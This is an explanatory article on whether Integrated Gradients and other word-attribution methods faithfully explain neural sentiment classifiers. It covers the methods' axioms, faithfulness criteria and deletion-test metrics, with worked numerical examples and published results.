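# Do Integrated Gradients and Other Word Attributions Faithfully Explain Sentiment Classifiers?

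## What does a word attribution claim, and what would make it faithful?

A sentiment classifier is a model that sorts text by the attitude it expresses, usually into positive and negative, sometimes with a neutral class between them. Most current ones are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular review was classified as positive. Word attribution is a common way to try to explain such a prediction, by giving each word or word piece a score for how much it contributed. Developers use these scores to look for errors in a model, and software often displays them as coloured highlights over the text. One of the best-known attribution methods is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for images, text and chemistry. Scores can look sensible without describing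 what the classifier relied on, and researchers still disagree about how to check whether they do describe it.

In *ferret*, a paper about a software library for comparing attribution methods, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) gave the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" to a version of the language model XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned for sentiment. Most readers will recognise the sentence as an insult, but the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.92, "neutral" 0.06 and "negative" 0.01. (The paper's text gives the prediction as "negative", which contradicts its printed output.) The researchers then scored each word for the positive label in six ways.

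| Word | Shapley values (Partition SHAP) | LIME | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients, no multiplication by input | Integrated Gradients, with multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
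| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

All six columns describe the same prediction by the same model, but they disagree about how the words affected it. In most of them, a positive score marks a word that pushed the model towards "positive" and a negative score marks one that pushed it away. (The plain gradient scores have no direction, for a reason explained below.) In the Shapley column, both uses of "great" counted towards the positive label, which would mean the model missed the joke. In the LIME column, the second "great" counted against that label and "nap" counted in its favour. In the last column, every word counted against the label, even though the model gave it 92 per cent.

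The attributions contradict each other only if they answer the same question, and it isn't clear that they do. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a list of scores doesn't determine how it should be interpreted. Read strictly, the Shapley scores predict amounts. Tampering with either occurrence of "great" should lower the model's output about three times as much as tampering with "movie", and tampering with "nap" should do nothing. Another reader might trust only the order of the words. A more cautious reader might keep only the top two words and ignore the scores, but it would still be unclear whether the prediction depends on those two words or whether they would be enough to produce it.

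### How the methods arrive at their scores

The classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sentence above has seven tokens. The classifier then looks up each token's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, in a table. The network turns the embeddings into one output score per class, then turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The predicted probability is the probability of the class the model chose. The gradient measures how fast an output score would change if one of the embedding numbers changed slightly. Each token has as many gradient values as embedding values, so a gradient method needs a rule for combining them into one score per token.

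Seven attribution methods come up repeatedly in work on sentiment classifiers. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) briefly defines most of them for text.

- The gradient method takes the length of the token's gradient vector. A length is never negative, so the score shows how strongly the output reacts to a token and not in which direction.
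- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and adds up the products. The result has a sign.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, often all-zero embeddings, to the real input, and multiplies by the difference between the two.
- Occlusion swaps one token at a time for a neutral stand-in and records how far the model's output falls.
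- LIME runs the classifier on many altered versions of the text, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses that model's weights as scores.
- Sampled Shapley values come from adding the tokens one at a time in random order, noting how the output changes as each arrives, and averaging over many orders. Seven tokens already have 5,040 possible orders, hence the sampling.
- Attention weights are numbers inside the network itself. They set how much each token feeds into the network's representation of the others, and some researchers read them directly as importance scores.

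A random ranking, words ordered by random scores, is what any of these has to beat.

Most of these methods also require choosing what to compare the input with. Sundararajan and colleagues define a feature's score as its contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline input. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause tacitly imagine the cause absent. The absence of a word is harder to define than the absence of light in a photograph, and the methods define it differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that every attribution method relies on assumptions of this sort.

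### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for distinguishing an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An explanation that looked like nonsense would at least make the judge suspicious.

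An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribes the model by design.

Conversely, an attribution can look wrong because the model is wrong, as may have happened with the nap sentence. A person marking the words that settle its sentiment would probably include "nap", which has a Shapley score of zero. But the model misclassified the sentence, and heavy reliance on "great" would explain the mistake rather well. Attanasio and colleagues draw this conclusion.

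Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement. People can't tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to test against. Human rationales, the words that annotators mark as the reason for a label, only show why a person would choose the label. Tests should not use gold labels, the correct answers in a dataset, either. An explanation method has to work on the model's mistakes too, and a test based on gold labels favours explanations of what the model should have done.

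The argument rules out people's opinions of an explanation as evidence that it is faithful, but it allows experiments in which the experimenter knows something about the model independently of the explanation. For instance, the experimenter may have planted a word in the training data and confirmed that the model learned to depend on it.

Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, accept that overlap with human rationales measures only plausibility, yet they propose learning automatic measures of plausibility, faithfulness or usefulness from human judgements. This seems reasonable for usefulness, since users know best what helps them. But Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies when the measure is of faithfulness, because the raters cannot see what the model relied on.

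Researchers still mix faithfulness with plausibility. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with two other methods on a classifier of movie-review sentences, and defines faithfulness as the extent to which highlighted tokens match features that "plausibly influence" the prediction. The assessment is qualitative, so the assessor will tend to judge highlights faithful if they look sensible.

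### Three assumptions behind the tests

If people can't judge faithfulness by looking, it has to be tested by experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the experiments in use by 2020 and traced them to three assumptions, which they described but did not endorse.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It supports tests that compare explanations across models. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose work Jacovi and Goldberg cite, trained models that imitate another model's decisions but yield different explanations. The assumption is doubtful, because two programs can sort a list by different procedures and return the same result every time. Integrated Gradients is nevertheless consistent with it, since Sundararajan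 and colleagues require that networks with identical outputs on every input get identical attributions. As a result, its scores describe how outputs depend on inputs and cannot show which of two internal routes a network took.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This justifies testing an attribution method by editing the input slightly. If swapping in a synonym changes the attribution scores a lot but not the prediction, the method looks unreliable. Citing experiments by Ju and colleagues, Manna and Sett (2024) object in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* that the scores may have changed because the model's reasoning changed, even though its prediction didn't.

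Deletion tests remove or mask words according to their attribution scores and measure how the prediction changes. The usual measures are comprehensiveness, which is the drop in predicted probability when the top-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency, which is the drop when only those words are kept. These tests depend on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Language often breaks the independence condition, as in "not bad", where each word's effect depends on the other.

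Sarpong and Commey illustrate the difficulty with a toy model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, whose output at the input (1, 1) is 1. Setting either feature to zero reduces the output to 0, which suggests that each feature is responsible for all of it. Integrated Gradients, starting from (0, 0), gives each feature ½. These scores add up to the output, but neither matches the drop of 1 caused by deleting a feature. The mismatch arises because the output depends on both features jointly, and any list with one number per feature has to divide it somehow.

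### Four things called sensitivity

Papers on these tests use "sensitivity" for several unrelated properties. A method can do well on one and badly on another, so it helps to give each property its own name.

| Name | What changes | What to look at | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity axiom | One feature differs between input and baseline input, and so do the predictions | That feature's score | Not zero |
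| Deletion test | The top-scoring words disappear | The model's prediction | A large change |
| Explanation stability | A small edit leaves the prediction as it was | The scores | Little change |
| Adversarial sensitivity | A small edit flips the prediction | The scores | A large change |

The axiom comes from Sundararajan and colleagues and is a property that one proves about a method without using a dataset. The other three are measurements. Yin and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean something related to the deletion test. They keep the top-scoring words in place, add noise to those words' embeddings, and look for the smallest amount that flips the prediction. They consider an explanation better if less noise is needed. To measure stability, they swap in synonyms while keeping the model's output within a set margin, and search for the swap that most changes the ranking of words.

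Adversarial sensitivity is Manna and Sett's term for the requirement that an attribution change when a near-identical sentence gets a different label. They argue that the model must have reasoned differently about the two sentences, and that a faithful attribution should reflect this. A method can meet this requirement and also be stable, because the two demands apply to different edits. A method that returned the same scores for every sentence would be perfectly stable but fail the adversarial test.

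### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers mostly used the three assumptions to reject methods, declaring a method unfaithful after finding a case in which it broke an assumption. They think this is unproductive, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and the two will always differ on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. In one of their examples, a method is unfaithful for a question-answering task but faithful for movie-review sentiment.

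Manna and Sett, who stay closer to the older approach, say that nobody has a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for faithfulness, so the practical course is to test several necessary conditions and reject the methods that fail. The two positions are partly compatible, because a very poor result can justify dropping a method even if faithfulness comes in degrees, though a good result on one test proves little.

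But measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a scale, which Jacovi and Goldberg left for others to find. One candidate, infidelity, expresses the strict reading of the scores as a formula. It is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where φ is the list of scores, s(x) is the model's output on input x, and I is a random change to the input. The formula averages the squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from another of the three.

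On the nap sentence, too, the higher-scoring method depends on the metric. The Shapley scores have higher comprehensiveness than full Integrated Gradients (0.41 versus 0.00) but a lower rank correlation with the effect of leaving out one word at a time (0.43 versus 0.52). Part of the reason is that the library discards words with negative scores before it deletes anything. Integrated Gradients gave every word in this sentence a negative score, so the library deleted no words and its comprehensiveness was 0.00.

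Shanklin and colleagues view faithfulness as a shared but incomplete requirement. An explanation's claim about the model must be accurate, but someone still has to specify what the claim is, which altered inputs are relevant to it, and how to combine the results. They therefore don't take such reversals as a sign that one measure is right and the others are wrong. If they're right, calling an attribution "fairly faithful" means little unless the test is named.

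*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for faithfulness. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effects of a stated family of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance. Validity requires the model to have been trained on inputs altered in that way. The second condition is hard for ordinary sentiment classifiers to meet because their training data consist of whole sentences and reviews. A review with half its words masked is out of distribution for such a model, and the model's output on it may have little to do with how it processes the original.

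## How does Integrated Gradients score the words of a sentence?

Integrated Gradients gradually changes a neutral baseline input into the full sentence and records how strongly the classifier's output responds to each word along the way. The user first chooses the baseline and which output to explain, normally the one for the predicted class. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with every embedding set to zero. They want the baseline to carry no signal and produce an output close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself and can be interpreted without reference to the baseline. Although no real text has all-zero embeddings, they argue that zeros work because training tends to leave unimportant words with short embedding vectors, and a zero vector is the extreme case.

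Integrated Gradients works on embeddings because, unlike words, they have intermediate values, such as the point halfway between nothing and "good". The algorithm divides the straight line from the baseline input to the real one into m equal steps. All the tokens move together, so halfway along the line the network receives every embedding midway between its baseline and real values, which is unlike anything in its training data. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the output with respect to every embedding number. For each number, it averages the gradients over the steps and multiplies the average by the number's real value minus its baseline value. A token with 768 embedding numbers then has 768 scores, which the algorithm adds up to get the token's score, much as Sundararajan and colleagues combine the colour channels of a pixel.

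In symbols, let xᵢⱼ be the jth embedding number of token i, and x′ᵢⱼ the same number in the baseline input. The token's score is

score(i) = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢⱼ] dα

where F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline input to 1 at the real one. In practice an average over m steps replaces the integral:

score(i) ≈ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢⱼ

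Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, whose output changed more irregularly with its input. Users can check the approximation because the exact scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the approximate scores add up to a total far from this difference, they need more steps.

### Why not use the plain gradient?

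Computing the gradient at the real input takes a single pass through the network, so the extra steps in Integrated Gradients need a justification. Sundararajan and colleagues give one with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x grows from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the baseline input is 0 and the real input is 2. Since x is the only feature, it must be responsible for the output's rise from 0 to 1. But f is flat at 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero there.

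Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole range from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. A five-step approximation uses the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, which are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and gives a score of 0.8. The shortfall from 1 is a sign that five steps are too few. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96.

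A sentiment classifier's output can flatten out in the same way. If a review is so plainly positive that its predicted probability of being positive is nearly 1, a small change to any one word may hardly move that probability, making the gradient small for every word.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned this complaint about gradients into a general requirement and added several others. They consider the first two below essential for any attribution method.

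- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline input differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this in the example above.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, whatever their internal design.
- **Completeness.** The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- **Linearity.** If a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, a·F₁ + b·F₂, then its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
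- **Dummy.** A feature that the function does not depend on at all gets a score of zero.
- **Symmetry preservation.** Suppose that swapping two features never changes the output, for any input. If the two also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline input, they get equal scores.

Integrated Gradients has all six properties. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two rival methods that pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, lack implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two tiny networks that compute the same function but subtract the number 1 at different points. The other two methods score the inputs differently in the two networks, while Integrated Gradients gives the same scores in both.

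Symmetry preservation matters little for sentences, because the output of most classifiers depends on word order, so swapping the contents of two positions will change the output for some sentences. Completeness always applies, and it means that the scores add up to the output for the sentence minus the output for the baseline input. The Integrated Gradients scores for "Great movie for a great nap!" are all negative and add up to −1.00, so the output was higher for the baseline input than for the sentence. This is possible even for a confident prediction. But if these scores were shares of the predicted probability of 0.92, the baseline input would need a probability of 1.92, which is impossible. Unless the approximation was very poor, the software must have explained some other output or rescaled the scores.

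### Is Integrated Gradients the only method that satisfies them?

The 2017 paper also claimed that the axioms single out Integrated Gradients. The argument starts from path methods, which generalise the algorithm by allowing other routes from the baseline input to the real one, with scores that depend on the route. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with the toy model from earlier, F = x₁x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For any rising route, the score of x₁ is the area of the unit square below the route, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always add up to 1, so completeness holds for every route. But a route that raises x₁ fully before x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, whereas the straight line gives each of them ½.

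In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues said that path methods are the only ones with implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, citing a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman on how to share the cost of a joint project. They also said that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. They allowed an exception for methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values, which use one path for each order of the features. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with baseline input (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line. Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

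Both claims turned out to be wrong as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, found that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In Friedman's setting, costs never fall when demand rises and nobody pays a negative share, whereas a network's output can fall as a feature grows, and attributions can be negative. As a counterexample, they describe a path that doubles back on itself. It satisfies the four axioms, but no average of one-directional paths gives the same scores. They repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when moving any feature from its baseline value towards its real value never lowers the output. The repaired theorem covers averages of one-directional path methods, which include Shapley values and many others besides Integrated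 Gradients.

The claim about symmetry fails for a simpler reason. The axiom restricts a method only where two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved elsewhere, and it also preserves symmetry. They admit that this path is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines without some justification. They also closed a gap in the proof of completeness. The theorem has to assume that the path mostly avoids points where the function has no partial derivatives, because there is nothing to integrate there. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives along the line x₁ = x₂.

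In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) later proved that several sets of axioms do single out Integrated Gradients.

| What the theorem assumes about the method | Properties that then leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| It follows a single one-directional path | Symmetry preservation; a change of units, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores alone |
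| It compares the input with a given baseline input | Linearity; completeness; non-decreasing positivity; no effect from a change of units; proportionality |
| It compares the input with a given baseline input | Linearity; completeness; dummy; a feature with a steeper effect everywhere never gets a lower score per unit of change |
| It compares the input with a given baseline input, for functions that have a power series | A product of powers divides its credit in proportion to the exponents; the scores of ever closer approximations approach those of the function |

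Only the theorem in the first row assumes a path, and even there the straight line follows from the proof, so Sarpong and Commey overstate when they comment that each characterisation fixes both the class of methods and the path in advance. The other theorems start from a wider class of methods but need more specialised axioms, such as proportionality. This axiom requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline input is zero. That makes good sense for investors who put money into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning, and it is hard to see why the numbers in a word's embedding should behave like sums of money.

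The rule about products shows how much the scores depend on the choice of axioms. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both features equal to 2 and a zero baseline input, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a hundred times as much credit as x₂, while Shapley values give them equal credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the Integrated Gradients split fairer, but they doubt that any single method is best and suggest using the less common axioms to decide where Integrated Gradients is suitable.

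All of these theorems take the baseline input as given. With F = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1. Shapley values have the same weakness. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that there are many ways to turn a prediction into the kind of game that Shapley's theorem covers. They call the uniqueness result "meaningless" because the resulting scores differ so much.

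Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate choosing a path from dividing the credit along it. Once the path is chosen, a short list of axioms and a technical condition leave only one way to divide the credit, the integral that Integrated Gradients uses. These axioms don't help choose the path, so the paper proposes learning it from data with a generative model that gradually turns noise into realistic inputs. In the ideal case, the learned path is again a straight line, and the method amounts to Integrated Gradients with a different baseline input for each example.

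### What happens with "not good"?

A constructed example illustrates what the axioms guarantee. Let g be 1 if a text contains "good" and 0 otherwise, and define n the same way for "not". Let the sentiment score be F = g − 2gn, with the baseline at (g, n) = (0, 0). "Good" alone scores 1, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores −1, which is a reasonable, though crude, model of negation.

To explain "not good", Integrated Gradients moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), keeping both words at the same strength α. The slope of F with respect to g is 1 − 2n, which is 1 − 2α on this path. It falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0. Increasing "good" raises the score in the first half of the path, while "not" is weak, but lowers it in the second half, so the two halves cancel. The slope with respect to n is −2g, which is −2α on the path and averages −1.

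| Method | good | not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Occlusion | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness here, since its attributions add up to −1 and F went from 0 to −1. The Shapley values are also 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". But neither word's attribution correctly predicts the effect of deleting it. Deleting "good" raises F from −1 to 0, although the word's attribution is 0. Deleting "not" raises F from −1 to 1, which is twice the change that its attribution of −1 would suggest.

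Occlusion gives the correct effect of deleting each word alone, because it measures that effect directly. But its scores don't predict the effect of deleting both words, since they add up to −3 and deleting both changes the classifier's score by only 1. Completeness ensures that the Integrated Gradients scores add up to the effect of deleting both. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes a similar comparison and concludes that occlusion better explains each feature in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of several together. The paper defines sensitivity-n, a property that holds if the scores of any n features add up to the change in output from removing them. Completeness with a zero baseline input covers only the case where n is the total number of features. The methods in the comparison satisfy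 sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

The disagreement in the table therefore comes from the product term, −2gn. Without it, the score would be g − 2n, and all three methods would give "good" 1 and "not" −2. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves the general result that occlusion, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all produce exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline input. Neural networks are useful for sentiment partly because they are not linear and can treat "good" differently after "not".

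Integrated Gradients still ranks the words correctly here, since "not" has both the larger attribution and the larger deletion effect. Many people use only the ranking, and a deletion test that did the same would find nothing wrong. But the sign of an attribution can mislead too. With a slightly weaker negation, F = g − 1.5gn, the text "not good" scores −0.5, and Integrated Gradients gives "good" 0.25 and "not" −0.75. The positive attribution suggests that deleting "good" would lower the score, but deleting it raises the score from −0.5 to 0.

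The axioms govern how a method divides credit for the difference between two outputs, F(x) and F(x′). An attribution can satisfy every axiom in the 2017 paper and still poorly predict how the classifier's output would change if one word were deleted. How often this happens with real classifiers and reviews depends on how strongly the words interact, so it has to be measured.

### A more general limit

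Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem extends well beyond toy examples. They consider a user who sees only the attributions and must decide how the model behaves near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls as a feature grows. The theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, provided the class of models is reasonably flexible, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these conditions, no rule for turning attributions into a decision has a better guarantee than random guessing.

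The proof depends on the baseline input. Completeness ties the scores to the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input the user cares about. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still have identical scores if their behavior further away is adjusted. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat above x = 1, illustrates this. At x = 2, with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 1, yet slightly raising or lowering x has no effect on the output. The plain gradient of 0 correctly describes this local behavior but misses the output's rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input.

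Bilodeau and colleagues warn in particular against taking a score of zero to mean that a feature has no effect. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The word "good" in "not good" has a clear effect even though its Shapley value is exactly zero.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that attributions are uninformative for any particular trained classifier. It covers changes to a feature that stop short of its baseline value, and deleting a word is a larger change. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, but those contained tables and images rather than text. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it on many altered inputs to find out. For example,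 to learn whether a review would still be classified as positive without the word "superb", one would delete the word and check the prediction.

### Why the 2017 authors chose axioms over experiments

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) decided not to rely on deletion tests. In image classification, researchers were already altering the pixels with the highest scores and checking how far the prediction fell. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the altered images may look unnatural, so the prediction may fall only because the network never saw anything like them in training. They also objected to measuring how much of the attribution fell inside boxes that people had drawn around objects, because a model may legitimately use the surroundings. In one of their examples, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf.

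Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would separate three possible causes of a bad result: artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. Suppose someone deletes the five top-scoring words from a negative review and the classifier remains just as confident. The method may have picked the wrong words, the classifier may rely on something odd, such as the length of the review, or the altered text may be so strange that the output for it means very little. They turned to axioms because a proof about the method holds for every model and dataset, and they believed this would rule out the method as a source of error.

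"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" describes a real difficulty, but its solution removes less of it than intended. In "not good", the method satisfies all the axioms and the model behaves as designed, yet a user can still draw a false conclusion from the score of zero. The paper acknowledges in its closing section that it does not address interactions between features. It also does not show that the three possible causes of a bad result are inseparable in principle. Planting a known word in the training data, for example, leaves fewer possible causes.

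Sundararajan and colleagues relied on human judgement of the highlighted words when they demonstrated Integrated Gradients on text. They trained a network to predict what type of answer a question calls for, then used the method to find the phrases that triggered each type. "How many" indicated a numeric answer, matching existing handwritten rules, and "total number" suggested a new rule. This agreement is evidence only that the attributions are plausible. The method also highlighted the name "charles" as a trigger for yes-or-no answers, which they considered an undesirable correlation that the network had learned. Replacing the name and rerunning the network would test that directly.

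## Does the prediction change when the top-scoring words are deleted?

Deletion tests rerun the classifier without the words that an attribution ranks highest, or with only those words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined comprehensiveness for the first test and sufficiency for the second in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes such measures as standard for estimating faithfulness.

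Let x be the full text, r the words that the attribution ranks highest, and x∖r the text without them. Let p be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. The class stays fixed, even if a deletion flips the prediction. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Either can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that deleting the words that supposedly supported the prediction raised the model's confidence in it.

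An attribution scores every word, so researchers must choose how many count as top-scoring. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and average the results. They also report the same averages for random scores, for comparison.

### A worked example

Consider an invented review of 20 words: "The plot is thin in places, but the acting is superb and the ending left me smiling all evening long." Suppose a classifier starts with a probability of 0.50 for "positive", adds 0.30 if the text contains "superb", adds 0.15 for "smiling" and subtracts 0.05 for "thin". The other 17 words have no effect. The full review gets 0.90.

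A good ranking puts "superb" first, "smiling" second and "thin" last, while a poor one puts "thin" ahead of the two positive words. The random columns give the average over all possible orders.

| Top words | Compr., good | Compr., poor | Compr., random | Suff., good | Suff., poor | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (none) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5% (1 word) | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
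| 10% (2 words) | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 20% (4 words) | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 50% (10 words) | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Deleting "superb" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, so comprehensiveness for one word is 0.30. Keeping only "superb" gives a probability of 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. Keeping only "superb" and "smiling" gives 0.95, which is higher than the 0.90 for the whole review because "thin" has been removed.

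The random ranking does better as more words are deleted. A random half of the review contains each influential word half the time, so deleting that half lowers the prediction by 0.20 on average. A method's score therefore means little without the random-deletion score for the same model and texts.

Methods also score higher on these measures if they distinguish words that support the predicted class from words that count against it. The plain gradient method ignores direction and would rank "thin" third in this example. With four words deleted, its comprehensiveness would be 0.40 instead of 0.45, even though it identified all three influential words.

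### Percentages of a short sentence

One per cent of 20 words is a fifth of a word. If the software rounds down, as in the table, it deletes nothing in the first bin, and every ranking gets the same score there. If it rounds up, the first two bins both delete one word, and the good ranking's comprehensiveness rises from 0.33 to 0.39. The published formula also adds up six terms and divides by six, although there are only five percentages. The extra term presumably stands for deleting nothing. With that term included and rounding down, the good ranking gets 0.28.

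The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of single sentences from film reviews, and its two-class version, SST-2, is one of the most common test sets for sentiment. Edin and colleagues found a median length of 19 words in a sample of 400 SST-2 sentences. Their sample of IMDb film reviews had a median of 132 words, so the top 1 per cent was about one word and the top half was 66. The film reviews in the ERASER benchmark average 774 tokens, so even the smallest bin, the top 1 per cent, holds about eight. A score of 0.3 on SST-2 therefore reflects the deletion of far fewer words than a score of 0.3 on long reviews.

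### Recent results for Integrated Gradients

Recent deletion tests on sentiment classifiers don't always include Integrated Gradients. In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) compare their own method with eleven others on reviews from Amazon, Yelp, SST-2 and IMDb, but not with Integrated Gradients. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tests Integrated Gradients on 1,821 SST-2 sentences and about 650 IMDb reviews, but compares it only with the paper's own method and one other variant. That comparison cannot show whether any of the three beats gradient times input or a random ranking.

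*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest recent figures. It tested two classifiers of IMDb reviews, an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads a text one token at a time, and a Transformer, which processes all the tokens together and uses attention to combine them. The deletion test removed words from the highest-scoring to the lowest and averaged the fall in the model's output over all the steps. The insertion test started from an uninformative input, added words back in the same order, and averaged the output for the predicted class. Deletion therefore resembles comprehensiveness and insertion resembles sufficiency, except that higher scores are better for both.

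| Method | LSTM, deletion | LSTM, insertion | Transformer, deletion | Transformer, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.798 | 0.832 | 0.634 | 0.766 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.796 | 0.832 | 0.739 | 0.760 |
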